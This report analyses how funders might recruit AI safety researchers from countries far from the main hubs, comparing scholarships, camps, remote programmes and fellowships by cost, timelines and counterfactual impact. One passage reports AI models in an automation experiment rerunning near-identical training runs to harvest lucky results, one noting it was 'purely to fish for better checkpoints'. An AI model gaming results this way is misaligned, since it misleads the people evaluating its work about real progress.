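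The shortage of senior people is also a weaker argument for the hubs than it first appears, because some of them live elsewhere. A machine learning professor in São Paulo could supervise students, and an experienced project manager in Nairobi could manage researchers. A funder who accepts the argument could still look abroad, but should look for senior people there.

Experienced people don't find it easy to enter the field either. One of 18 professionals interviewed while trying to do so described a hiring process of eight stages over eight months for a role managing a small team. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. A public health specialist who had spent most of a long career in government said several people had told them that former government employees are too rigid for AI safety. Until employers get better at judging careers from other fields, a campaign to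 attract senior people could leave many of them waiting for jobs.

Some programmes also have room for more beginners. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have capacity for. These fellowships get too few applicants whom the selectors consider good enough, so a strong candidate from abroad could join without displacing anyone.

Beginners can also become mentors or employers quickly, and finding one who does creates places for many others. Marius Hobbhahn paused a doctorate to join MATS in early 2023, then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and now supplies mentors to SPAR. Kidd was a physics doctoral student in Queensland, far from any hub, and two research organisations had rejected him before he joined the pilot of the programme he now runs. Both stories are hand-picked successes from *The case for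 AI safety capacity-building work*.

Most employers in the MATS interviews currently want researchers who can run experiments quickly within someone else's research programme. But a majority of the technical organisations expected people who start entirely new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over the routine experiments. Such people are rare everywhere, which is a reason to search widely for them and to admit only a few.

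### People who would come anyway

A search also achieves little if the people it finds would have reached the hubs without it. Most of India's top 100 engineering entrants in 2010 later moved abroad. A blog post, *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, describes talented people leaving for better salaries in the United States, though this is one writer's impression. If the best people already move, a funder could wait for them to arrive and spend its money on supervising them.

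This argument is strong for the very top of the list but weakens quickly below it. About 640 of the top 1,000 Indian entrants had stayed in India. Olympiad contestants with equal scores also earn doctorates at different rates, which shows that many able people never become researchers. Past migration rates are a poor guide for Iranians and Nigerians, now that the United States bars many of them from entering to study.

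Moving to a hub also doesn't necessarily lead people into alignment research. An engineer from Chennai can earn a doctorate at Stanford, join a chip company and live half an hour from several alignment groups without considering the work. Neel Nanda was already at Cambridge, with friends in the effective altruism movement, and still expected to go into finance. For people like this, an introduction and a good internship may help more than relocating.

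Some people would have entered the field without support, but later. Julian Hazell, who worked on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, believes he would probably have entered it without a career grant and a fellowship, but that they made him useful much faster. Catherine Brewer guessed that having friends at Oxford who took AI safety seriously had saved about six months.

The value of bringing people into the field sooner depends on how long human researchers will remain useful. Suppose outreach brings someone in after one year instead of three. If human researchers remain useful for another 30 years, that person works for 29 years instead of 27, a gain of 7%. If they remain useful for only five years, the person works for four years instead of two, which doubles their contribution. Someone who believes that time is short should therefore give less weight to the claim that talented people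 would enter the field anyway, provided that those people can start work soon.

### Harm from outreach

In 2023 a Brazilian organiser who had worked on Condor Camp described how recruitment in low- and middle-income countries could backfire, drawing on that experience and on conversations with dozens of people running similar projects around the world.

The worst period followed the collapse of FTX, when several scandals damaged the effective altruism movement. In Brazil, India and Mexico, professors and other experts warned newcomers that AI safety resembled a doomsday cult and lacked rigour. The organiser believed these warnings put some people off, and at the time wrote a memo calling for the field to slow its expansion into new countries.

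Amateur work is also a danger in a country with no established alignment researchers, because officials and professors may judge the whole subject by the first group they meet. If that group is unprepared, they may turn instead to one of the many other organisations that want to advise them about AI. Governments could also take a warning about powerful AI mainly as a sign that they are falling behind, and respond by trying to build it faster.

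Recruiting for alignment research can also supply people to the AI development it is meant to make safer. The organiser had met some of the recruits who moved abroad for fellowships and ended up making models more capable. The organiser admitted that the line between safety and capabilities work is unclear, since interpretability research can help developers improve their models as well as check them.

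All of this is anecdotal, and the organiser gave several reasons to doubt it. Public interest in AI had risen sharply after ChatGPT's release, so it might have been better to move fast and shape the debate before others did. Or field-building might be harmful overall, in which case even cautious projects were a mistake. Poorer countries also differ so much that advice for Brazil could be wrong for Kenya. The organiser recommended starting with something modest, such as teaching a small group of colleagues, and getting criticism from experienced people before approaching anyone in government.

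The subject has become more respectable since then. By November 2025, the International AI Safety Report had an advisory panel with representatives from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, according to its *Second Key Update* (2025). The panel gives technical feedback and endorses no policy, but a professor in Mexico City would now find it harder to dismiss the whole field as a cult. The field could still lose the support of a particular department or ministry because of an embarrassing local project.

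Organisers also have a better answer to governments that want to catch up. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* presents safety as a condition for lasting innovation, so officials don't have to choose between the two. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* describes the region's countries as consumers of AI, with little control over computing power or access to models. If so, a careless workshop in Bogotá is unlikely to speed up the most advanced systems, though people who leave Bogotá for San Francisco could still do so.

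How much those people matter depends on how good they are. One more technical researcher would add about 0.17% to McAleese's count of 600, while one more engineer adds a much smaller share to AI companies with many thousands of employees. For ordinary recruits, the field could probably lose several people to capabilities work for each one it gains and still come out ahead. The same reasoning doesn't apply to exceptional recruits, because the olympiad contestants on OpenAI's founding team helped change the whole industry. A programme that searches for such people should test their motives carefully and publish how many of its alumni now build more capable models.

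80,000 Hours concluded in 2026 that field-building does more good than harm. It argued that people usually notice when advice doesn't suit them, and that few give up on AI safety after one bad impression. But it acknowledged that people who stay away are hard to survey, and that the most capable may be the easiest to discourage because they have good alternatives. Bergal likewise believes the benefits have outweighed substantial harms, including the actions of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving both recruit people or pay for recruitment, so their confidence isn't strong evidence by itself.

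### How much time is left

A 16-year-old whom a programme finds today might need two more years of school, four years at university and two years of research training. That student would start useful work around the end of 2034.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a much earlier target for an automated AI researcher, March 2028, which is only 15 months away, and points out that such a system could also work on alignment. The company said it had already built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. One commenter on Bergal's article guessed that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI at research, and suggested putting less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment.

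Other forecasts allow far more time. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. The survey asked about an AI system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Conditional on that agreement, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

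Those dates leave out the 20% chance that the system doesn't arrive this century. Including it lowers the chance of arrival by 2039 to about 20% (0.25 × 0.8) and moves the median to roughly 2057. Combining medians like this is only approximate.

OpenAI's target and the panel's forecast are also about different events. AI could do most alignment research long before it could replace the best lawyers, architects and accountants, so both dates could be right. The date for alignment research matters more for finding researchers, and it could fall well before 2050.

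Recent tests give mixed evidence about how close that date is. In November OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) estimated that its agents had completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

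*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found larger weaknesses. It tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research, the models showed poor taste. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings.

An earlier Epoch experiment, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), tested whether models could invent a new training method. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips to beat a strong existing method. Owen and Bye compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. After allowing for training time, the better model achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods. Both models also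 repeated nearly identical training runs to benefit from lucky results, and one wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

Such weaknesses may not last. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast. Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) reported in October that the best models scored 65% on Epoch's work tasks. By November the best score was 82%, although the tasks or grading may have changed slightly between the two rounds. In the title of a METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

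Forecasters have also struggled to keep up. The institute's experts expected the best model to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Longer-term forecasts also swing. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, every tracked forecaster who changed their estimate between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, while all but one of the changes in 2025 were towards later dates.

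A funder therefore can't be confident in either 2028 or 2050, but can ask which interventions would produce useful work in time. The delays below are rough estimates based on the careers and programmes described above.

| Intervention | Time before useful research | If AI automates most research in 2028 | If it does so in the late 2030s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel and visa help for people with fellowship offers | Months | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
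| Grants for machine learning researchers to switch subject | Under a year | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| Outreach to graduates and professionals | About a year | Worthwhile for people who can start at once | Worthwhile |
| Remote mentorship | One to two years | Only for people with technical skills | Worthwhile |
| Undergraduate scholarships | Four to eight years | Too late | Worthwhile for most |
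| Outreach to school students | About eight years | Too late for nearly all | A few years of work |
| New research groups without senior staff | Up to ten years | Too late | Barely in time |

If the change comes around 2050, every intervention in the table has time to work, and scholarships and local institutions benefit most from the extra years.

Bergal agrees that short timelines weaken the case for working with school students. But in most other recruitment, Bergal has often seen people, even university students, do their first useful work less than a year after getting involved. Someone replying to Bergal added that some school students are equally fast. These are probably the quickest cases, so a year is a better estimate for unusually prepared people than for everyone a programme reaches.

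Automation might also leave some work for people. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. In Epoch's test, someone had to inspect the models' experiments to discover that the improvements were largely luck. Such checking matters even more when an experiment is meant to show that a system is safe, but it requires judgement, which beginners usually lack. A funder that expects automated research in 2028 should therefore spend most of its money on experienced people, wherever they live, and on the few newcomers who can learn very quickly.

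The longer forecasts still justify some long-term work. If the chance of the institute's broader milestone arriving by 2039 is only about 20%, refusing to support anyone under 18 would be a large bet on a fast outcome. But teaching mathematics to gifted teenagers benefits them even if they never work on alignment, so governments and education charities also have reasons to pay for it. Alignment funders have few partners for the fastest interventions, so their limited money is better spent there.

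### Whether a narrow field makes the same mistakes

All the arguments for concentration depend on the assumption that one more good researcher is worth about the same wherever they learned to think about AI. That assumption could be wrong if people in the hubs share the same mistakes.

Suppose 100 researchers each estimate how dangerous a new training method is. If their errors are independent, averaging the estimates removes most of the error. If they all learned from the same few mentors, their errors will tend to point in the same direction, and averaging does much less. When every pair of researchers has errors with correlation *r*, a group of *n* people is worth this many independent ones:

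*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.3, the 100 researchers are worth about 3.3 independent people. Adding 100 more from the same background leaves that number at about 3.3. Adding ten equally good researchers whose errors are independent of the group's would raise it to about 13, provided their views were given the right weight. The 0.3 is made up, and nobody appears to have measured the real correlation, but the example shows why a few outsiders could be more valuable than many additional insiders.

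There are good reasons to suspect the field's errors are correlated. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that Coefficient Giving supplies well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and the funder's own survey suggests that many people entered the field through programmes it pays for. Five people involved in hiring said that organisations judge candidates' values partly by how familiar they are with the community, such as which events they have attended and what vocabulary they use. This favours people who already think like the employer. But all of this is evidence of shared influences, and people with shared influences can still be right.

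The clearest blind spots concern how AI works in particular places. *Why the global AI safety agenda cannot see African harms*, by Liz Orembo in Tech Policy Press (July 2026), argues that international efforts mostly measure risks from the abilities of powerful models and neglect harms that arise when people deploy AI in African conditions. Research institutions from Asia, Africa and Latin America have formed a network to test AI in their own languages and settings, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South*. The Brazilian tests of Portuguese prompts found failures that a team working only in English would have missed.

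These examples show that local knowledge improves the testing of AI systems, but not that someone from Nairobi would have different ideas about how to detect a model that deceives its developers. A person's discipline or mentor may matter more for that than their birthplace. People in the hubs also disagree sharply. In the discussion under Bergal's article, one participant called most current alignment work useless, while in the article itself, Redwood's Buck Shlegeris was glad of the huge amount of safety research that MATS had helped to produce.

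Moving people to Berkeley is the least promising way to foster intellectual independence, because newcomers would learn from the same mentors and look for jobs with the same employers. A research group in Buenos Aires or Bangalore with its own senior staff and funding would be freer to pursue ideas the hubs had dismissed, but such groups are the slowest to build. Someone who believes that the field shares serious mistakes and that little time remains would do better to fund established researchers from other disciplines and countries and let them choose their own questions.

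Fellowships could test fairly cheaply whether training in a hub makes people think alike. They could ask researchers from different places and disciplines to predict the results of the same 50 unpublished experiments, then check whether people trained in the hubs tend to be wrong about the same ones.

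## Comparing the interventions by cost, time and people gained

Funders who disagree about scholarships, camps, remote programmes and local fellowships mostly disagree about a few quantities, such as how many people keep going and how many would have entered the field anyway. One formula combines them:

extra researchers = people reached × share who take an interest × share who persist × share who find a post × share who would not have come anyway

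Each share applies to the people who remain after the previous step. Suppose a camp reaches 100 people. If half take an interest, half of those persist and a fifth of those find a post, the camp has five alumni in research. If three of the five would have become researchers without the camp, it has added two researchers.

Researchers who start later should count for less if early work matters more. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, because people who join a young subfield early have more influence on its direction. At that rate, a researcher who starts in six years is worth about a quarter (0.8⁶ = 0.26) of one who starts today. The Center also considers a 30% rate plausible, and acknowledges that others expect the best safety work to need future models, which would justify a lower rate.

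The Center for AI Safety built a more detailed model that also accounts for each participant's ability, topic and chance of staying in AI over a 60-year career. For every $1 million, it estimated 4.7 "quality-adjusted research years" from the Atlas Fellowship and 340 from small research stipends for undergraduates. It described most of its inputs as first-pass guesses. Adjusting for delay, productivity and people leaving AI cut the estimates for its four student programmes by factors of roughly 20 to 70 but didn't change their order, which is a reason to trust such a model's ranking more than its totals.

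### What programmes cost per participant

Few alignment programmes publish a cost per participant, but their budgets and headcounts allow rough estimates.

| Programme | Format | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, low budget | Three months, remote | $490 |
| AI Safety Camp, with stipends | Three months, remote | $1,960 |
| ML4Good | About eight days, in person | €1,500 |
| Condor Camp, South Africa | One week, in person | $2,500 to $2,800 |
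| ARENA | Five weeks, London | About $12,300 |
| Cooperative AI fellowship, Cape Town | Three months, in person | $20,500 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, Berkeley or London | Up to $62,000, before housing, meals, travel and staff |

Stipends explain much of the difference between the two figures for AI Safety Camp. For one edition, AI Safety Camp budgeted $313,000 for about 160 people, including $185,000 for stipends. For the next edition, *Funding Case* (Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch, 2024) offered donors a choice of 25 projects for $40,000 or 40 projects with stipends for $300,000.

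ML4Good runs short bootcamps in several regions. Carolina Oliveira, who used to work there, put the average cost of a bootcamp at €30,000 for about 20 people, with lower venue costs in Brazil and Colombia than in Britain.

ARENA teaches machine learning skills for alignment. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* records a 2025 grant to it of about $1.04 million. ARENA (2026) appears to count its January 2026 course, which had 29 participants, in that grant period. The two courses before it had 27 and 28. If the grant covered all three courses and was their only funding, it comes to about $12,300 per participant. Participants on the course after January's estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the same material alone. The course therefore saved them less than five weeks, which is poor value at that price, but one participant told ARENA that the main benefit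 was the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

The MATS figure combines a stipend of $6,400 a month with a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks. MATS advertised both amounts for winter 2027. Many fellows will presumably use less than the full computing budget.

### Four ways to spend $1 million

The table below applies the formula to four programmes for people outside the usual countries. "Measured" means researchers collected the figure, "reported" means a programme supplied it, and "assumed" means it is a guess. Some measured and reported figures come from other groups of people, so they are only approximate here.

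| | Scholarship | Outreach camp | Remote programme | Local fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | $250,000 (assumed) | $2,770 (reported) | $1,960 (reported) | $20,500 (reported) |
| People reached | 4 | 361 | 510 | 49 |
| Take an interest | 10% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) |
| Persist | 50% (measured) | 40% (assumed) | 50% (measured) | 80% (assumed) |
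| Find a post | 50% (assumed) | 15% (assumed) | 15% (reported) | 50% (assumed) |
| Would not have come anyway | 70% (assumed) | 60% (assumed) | 40% (measured) | 40% (assumed) |
| **Extra researchers** | **0.07** | **6.5** | **15.3** | **7.8** |
| Years of delay | 6 (assumed) | 3 (assumed) | 2 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) |
| **After 20% yearly discount** | **0.02** | **3.3** | **9.8** | **6.2** |

The scholarship is a full award at a university like Oxford. Its persistence figure is based on the share of top olympiad scorers from low-income and lower-middle-income countries who earned doctorates, which was 53%.

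The three middle shares for the camp multiply to 3%, a little below the 4% in Condor Camp's survey of its Brazilian alumni. The survey figure probably overstates the true share. The 60% is lower than the 82% of participants who doubted they would have done as well without the camp.

Two of the remote programme's shares come from *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024), an Arb Research study of 101 people from three remote editions. It found that 48 had published something on AI or AI safety. Of these, 21 had published nothing in the area before the camp, apart from their camp projects. Only eight of the 21 (38%) lacked earlier research experience in AI or a related field and so had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. The 15% for posts fits Kairos's count of about 80 full-time jobs among more than 800 participants.

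*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reports that roughly 80% of alumni are still in the field. For the fellowship, the table uses half that rate, 40%, because a fellow in Cape Town has few employers nearby.

The remote programme costs the least per extra researcher, at about $65,000 before discounting, compared with $128,000 for the fellowship and $154,000 for the camp. Holton and Yagudin's estimate for AI Safety Camp is lower, at $12,000 to $30,000 (at most $60,000), mainly because they counted people who began publishing, whether or not they found a post. The fellowship costs less than twice as much per extra researcher as the remote programme, and the inputs are too uncertain for that difference to justify choosing one over the other.

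The scholarship's poor result is much more certain. It costs about $14 million per extra alignment researcher, mostly because an award is expensive and few scholars will choose the field. Cheaper degrees would improve this result, but not enough. Haushofer and Nerland, who run and help to govern Malengo, a charity that helps Ugandan school leavers study in Germany, put the cost of one more student at $30,012. A million dollars would pay for 33 such students and, at the same rates, produce about 0.6 researchers. Even if all 33 took an interest in alignment, about six would become researchers. The progress of Malengo's students so far suggests that they will need five to eight years to finish their courses.

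Malengo's students repay the cost from their later income, so the same money could eventually support more people. But GiveWell's *Malengo — Core Operations (January 2024)* lists graduation rates, the share of students who stay abroad and the cost per person as major uncertainties.

These costs also cover only the period before someone finds a post. Holton and Yagudin estimated that a non-profit funder pays about $80,000 a year to support an AI safety researcher. If the same funder also supports the researcher for five years, that adds $400,000, and the total comes to about $465,000 for a researcher from the remote programme, $528,000 for one from the fellowship and $554,000 for one from the camp. The most expensive total is only 19% above the cheapest, so a funder who expects to pay the salaries should care more about how good the researchers are than about the cost of finding them. If a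 company or government pays the salaries instead, the cost of finding people matters much more.

### Where the ranking changes

Changing one input at a time, with the discount included, shows how easily the local fellowship overtakes the remote programme.

| Input | Value above | Fellowship leads if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence in the remote programme | 50% | Below 32% |
| Remote recruits who would not have come anyway | 40% | Below 26% |
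| Fellows who would not have come anyway | 40% | Above 63% |
| Delay before remote participants start useful work | 2 years | Over 4 years |
| Value of a mentor's hour | $0 | Over $70 |

Persistence could easily be below 32%. In the olympiad trial, only 15% of students took part throughout the online course. At 15%, the remote programme would produce 2.9 researchers after discounting and fall behind the camp as well. People who apply for a research project may persist more than those students, but a remote programme that fills its places quickly with little screening could have a persistence rate close to the trial's.

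The counterfactual share is just as uncertain. Holton and Yagudin also surveyed former participants, and four of the 24 who replied said that the camp had been pivotal in starting them on alignment research. If it was pivotal for nobody else, the camp converted only 1.6% of its 249 participants. The table implies 3%, and Holton and Yagudin's preferred range is 5 to 10%. At 1.6%, the remote programme drops to 5.2 researchers after discounting, fewer than the fellowship, while at 5% it has 16 and comes out well ahead.

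Selective programmes also risk counting people who would have entered the field without them. At the end of its summer 2026 course, ARENA reported that six of its 26 participants were about to start full-time jobs in AI safety or alignment, but all six had secured those jobs before the course began. A local fellowship could do better by choosing people who can't get visas for Berkeley or London. It would beat the remote programme if more than 63% of its fellows would otherwise have left the field.

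A higher discount rate favours quick programmes, but it would have to reach about 49% a year before the fellowship moved ahead. Assuming a fixed date for automation has a stronger effect, because anyone who starts after that date contributes nothing. If human research remains useful for ten more years, the remote programme produces about 122 years of work (15.3 people × 8 years) and the fellowship produces 70. If it remains useful for only three, the remote programme produces about 15 years of work, the fellowship about 16, and the camp and scholarship none.

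The two-year delay assumed for remote participants may be too long for the best of them. Kairos now estimates that its most promising participants, roughly the top tenth in SPAR's case, start having an impact within 5 to 9 months, down from one to three years. If all remote participants were that quick, the remote programme would stay ahead even if automation came very early.

### When mentors are scarcer than money

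A SPAR mentor who gives six hours a week to four people for three months spends about 20 hours on each of them. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* says fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. If a local fellow gets two hours a week, that comes to 26 hours over three months.

With 1,000 mentor hours and unlimited money, the remote programme could take 50 people and would gain 1.5 researchers, or 1.0 after discounting. The fellowship could take 38 people and would gain 6.2, or 4.9 after discounting. The fellowship now gains about five times as many researchers after discounting, because a much larger share of its participants go on to a post. It would stay ahead until each fellow needed about ten hours of a mentor's time a week.

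Both money and mentors are limited, so a funder can add a price for each mentor hour to the cost of a place. The two programmes cost the same overall if a mentor hour is priced at about $70. Holton and Yagudin give base salaries of $200,000 to $300,000 for technical staff at private AI organisations, which is $100 to $150 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. They put the cost of supporting a graduate student at about $60,000 a year, or $30 an hour. The remote programme is therefore better if graduate students do the mentoring, and the fellowship is better if the mentors would otherwise do research at a leading company.

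This is a reason for remote programmes to use junior mentors, as AI Safety Camp does by letting up-and-coming researchers lead projects. But junior mentors may also produce fewer researchers, and nobody appears to have published results broken down by mentor seniority. The price of a mentor's hour should also be lower when participants do work that the mentor would otherwise do.

Camps and scholarships need few alignment mentors, but their alumni will need mentors later. If fellowships have no room for these alumni, a smaller share of them will find posts.

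### When a few people do most of the work

So far, every extra researcher has counted equally. Suppose instead that 5% of researchers are exceptional and each produces 20 times as much as an ordinary one. They would then do about half of all the work, and the average researcher would produce 1.95 times as much as an ordinary one (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20).

If the same share of participants is exceptional in every programme, the ranking doesn't change. But if careful selection raises the fellowship's share from 5% to 11%, the fellowship matches the remote programme. A small improvement in selection can therefore matter as much as a large difference in cost. Kairos concentrates on its most promising participants because it also assumes that a few people produce much of the value.

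Even if every scholar who entered alignment were exceptional, $1 million spent on scholarships would yield the equivalent of about 0.4 ordinary researchers after discounting, compared with 19 from the remote programme.

Contacting the same medallists without paying for their degrees looks far better. By the earlier estimate, an hour's call to each of a year's roughly 1,000 medallists would cost $100,000. If 1% took an interest, and the other percentages and the delay were the same as for the scholarship, the calls would add 1.75 researchers, or 0.46 after discounting. If all of them were exceptional, they would be worth about nine ordinary researchers, while the same $100,000 would add about two through the remote programme. The calls would remain the better option as long as at least two or three medallists in 1,000 took an interest.

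But if medallists are no more likely to be exceptional than anyone else, the calls would be worth only 0.9 ordinary researchers and would lose the comparison. The case for targeted outreach depends mainly on whether olympiad results predict exceptional alignment research, which nobody has tested. There are also too few medallists for a funder to spend $1 million this way.

Programmes are also hard to judge by their results because a few researchers produce much of the output. If 5% of researchers are exceptional, a programme that adds 15 researchers has a 46% chance of adding no exceptional ones, so two equally good programmes could easily look very different after one year.

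### Studies that would replace the assumptions

Random assignment would give the most convincing measure of a programme's counterfactual effect. Mentors could accept their clear favourites as usual, then fill the remaining places by lottery from a longer list of acceptable candidates. Comparing the lottery's winners and losers a few years later would show what difference a place made.

The table implies that 40% of local fellows find a post and that 24% would have found one anyway. A trial would need about 130 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. With ten fellows a year, the Cape Town fellowship would take 13 years to fill one group, so several fellowships would have to pool their results. For the remote programme, the predicted shares are only 7.5% and 4.5%, so a trial would need about 980 people in each group. Measuring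 an earlier outcome would be easier. If a place raised the share of people still doing research after a year from 30% to 50%, 90 people in each group would be enough, and SPAR could run that trial in a single round.

No alignment programme appears to have assigned places at random, but Malengo has done so with places to study abroad. Haushofer and Nerland report early results for 318 applicants, 157 of whom got a place, and the final sample will have at least 850. Those with a place earned $843 a month more from work than those without one, after adjusting for purchasing power, when most had been in the programme for about a year. Income is a poor guide to research output, but the trial shows that an organisation can run a lottery for something as valuable as a funded move to another country.

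Travel grants would be cheaper to test. A funder could use a lottery to award grants among people who have a fellowship offer but say they can't afford to go. If half of those without a grant found the money elsewhere and attended, compared with 80% of those with one, about 36 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Measuring the effect on their careers would need a larger sample.

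Instead of running a lottery, a programme could compare applicants just above and just below its admission line, much as Ganguli did with grants to Soviet scientists. It could use past records, and nobody would lose a place for the sake of the study. But higher-ranked applicants tend to do better whether or not they are admitted, and adjusting for that takes roughly three times as many people as a lottery. The local fellowship would need almost 800 applicants close to the line. MATS made 126 offers and put 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026, so it would need at least four rounds of that size.

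MATS also has to choose the right cutoff for comparing applicants on either side. Most applicants who passed its automated screen got no offer, so passing had little effect on who became a fellow. Comparing the last applicant each mentor chose with the next person on that mentor's list would work better. No alignment programme appears to have published either comparison.

Tracking rejected applicants by country would help show how many people far from the hubs enter the field without help. If the share is around 20%, about 250 rejected applicants from a country would be enough to estimate it to within five percentage points. SPAR received 6,000 applications in one round, so it probably has enough rejected applicants to do this for several countries or regions. The estimates would replace a guess with data from the relevant places, but they would not measure the programme's effect, because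 rejected applicants are weaker on average than accepted ones.

Again, nobody seems to have published such figures. Holton and Yagudin followed only participants, and Clay's dataset covers only people who completed or were attending a fellowship. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a database of programme participants and job applicants, and says it could be used to track programmes' impact. The pilot is limited to organisations in the United States, so it would need partners elsewhere before it could cover many of the people this report is about. People can also opt out, and those who have given up on AI safety have the least reason to stay in, so the database would probably overstate the share of rejected applicants who remain in the field.
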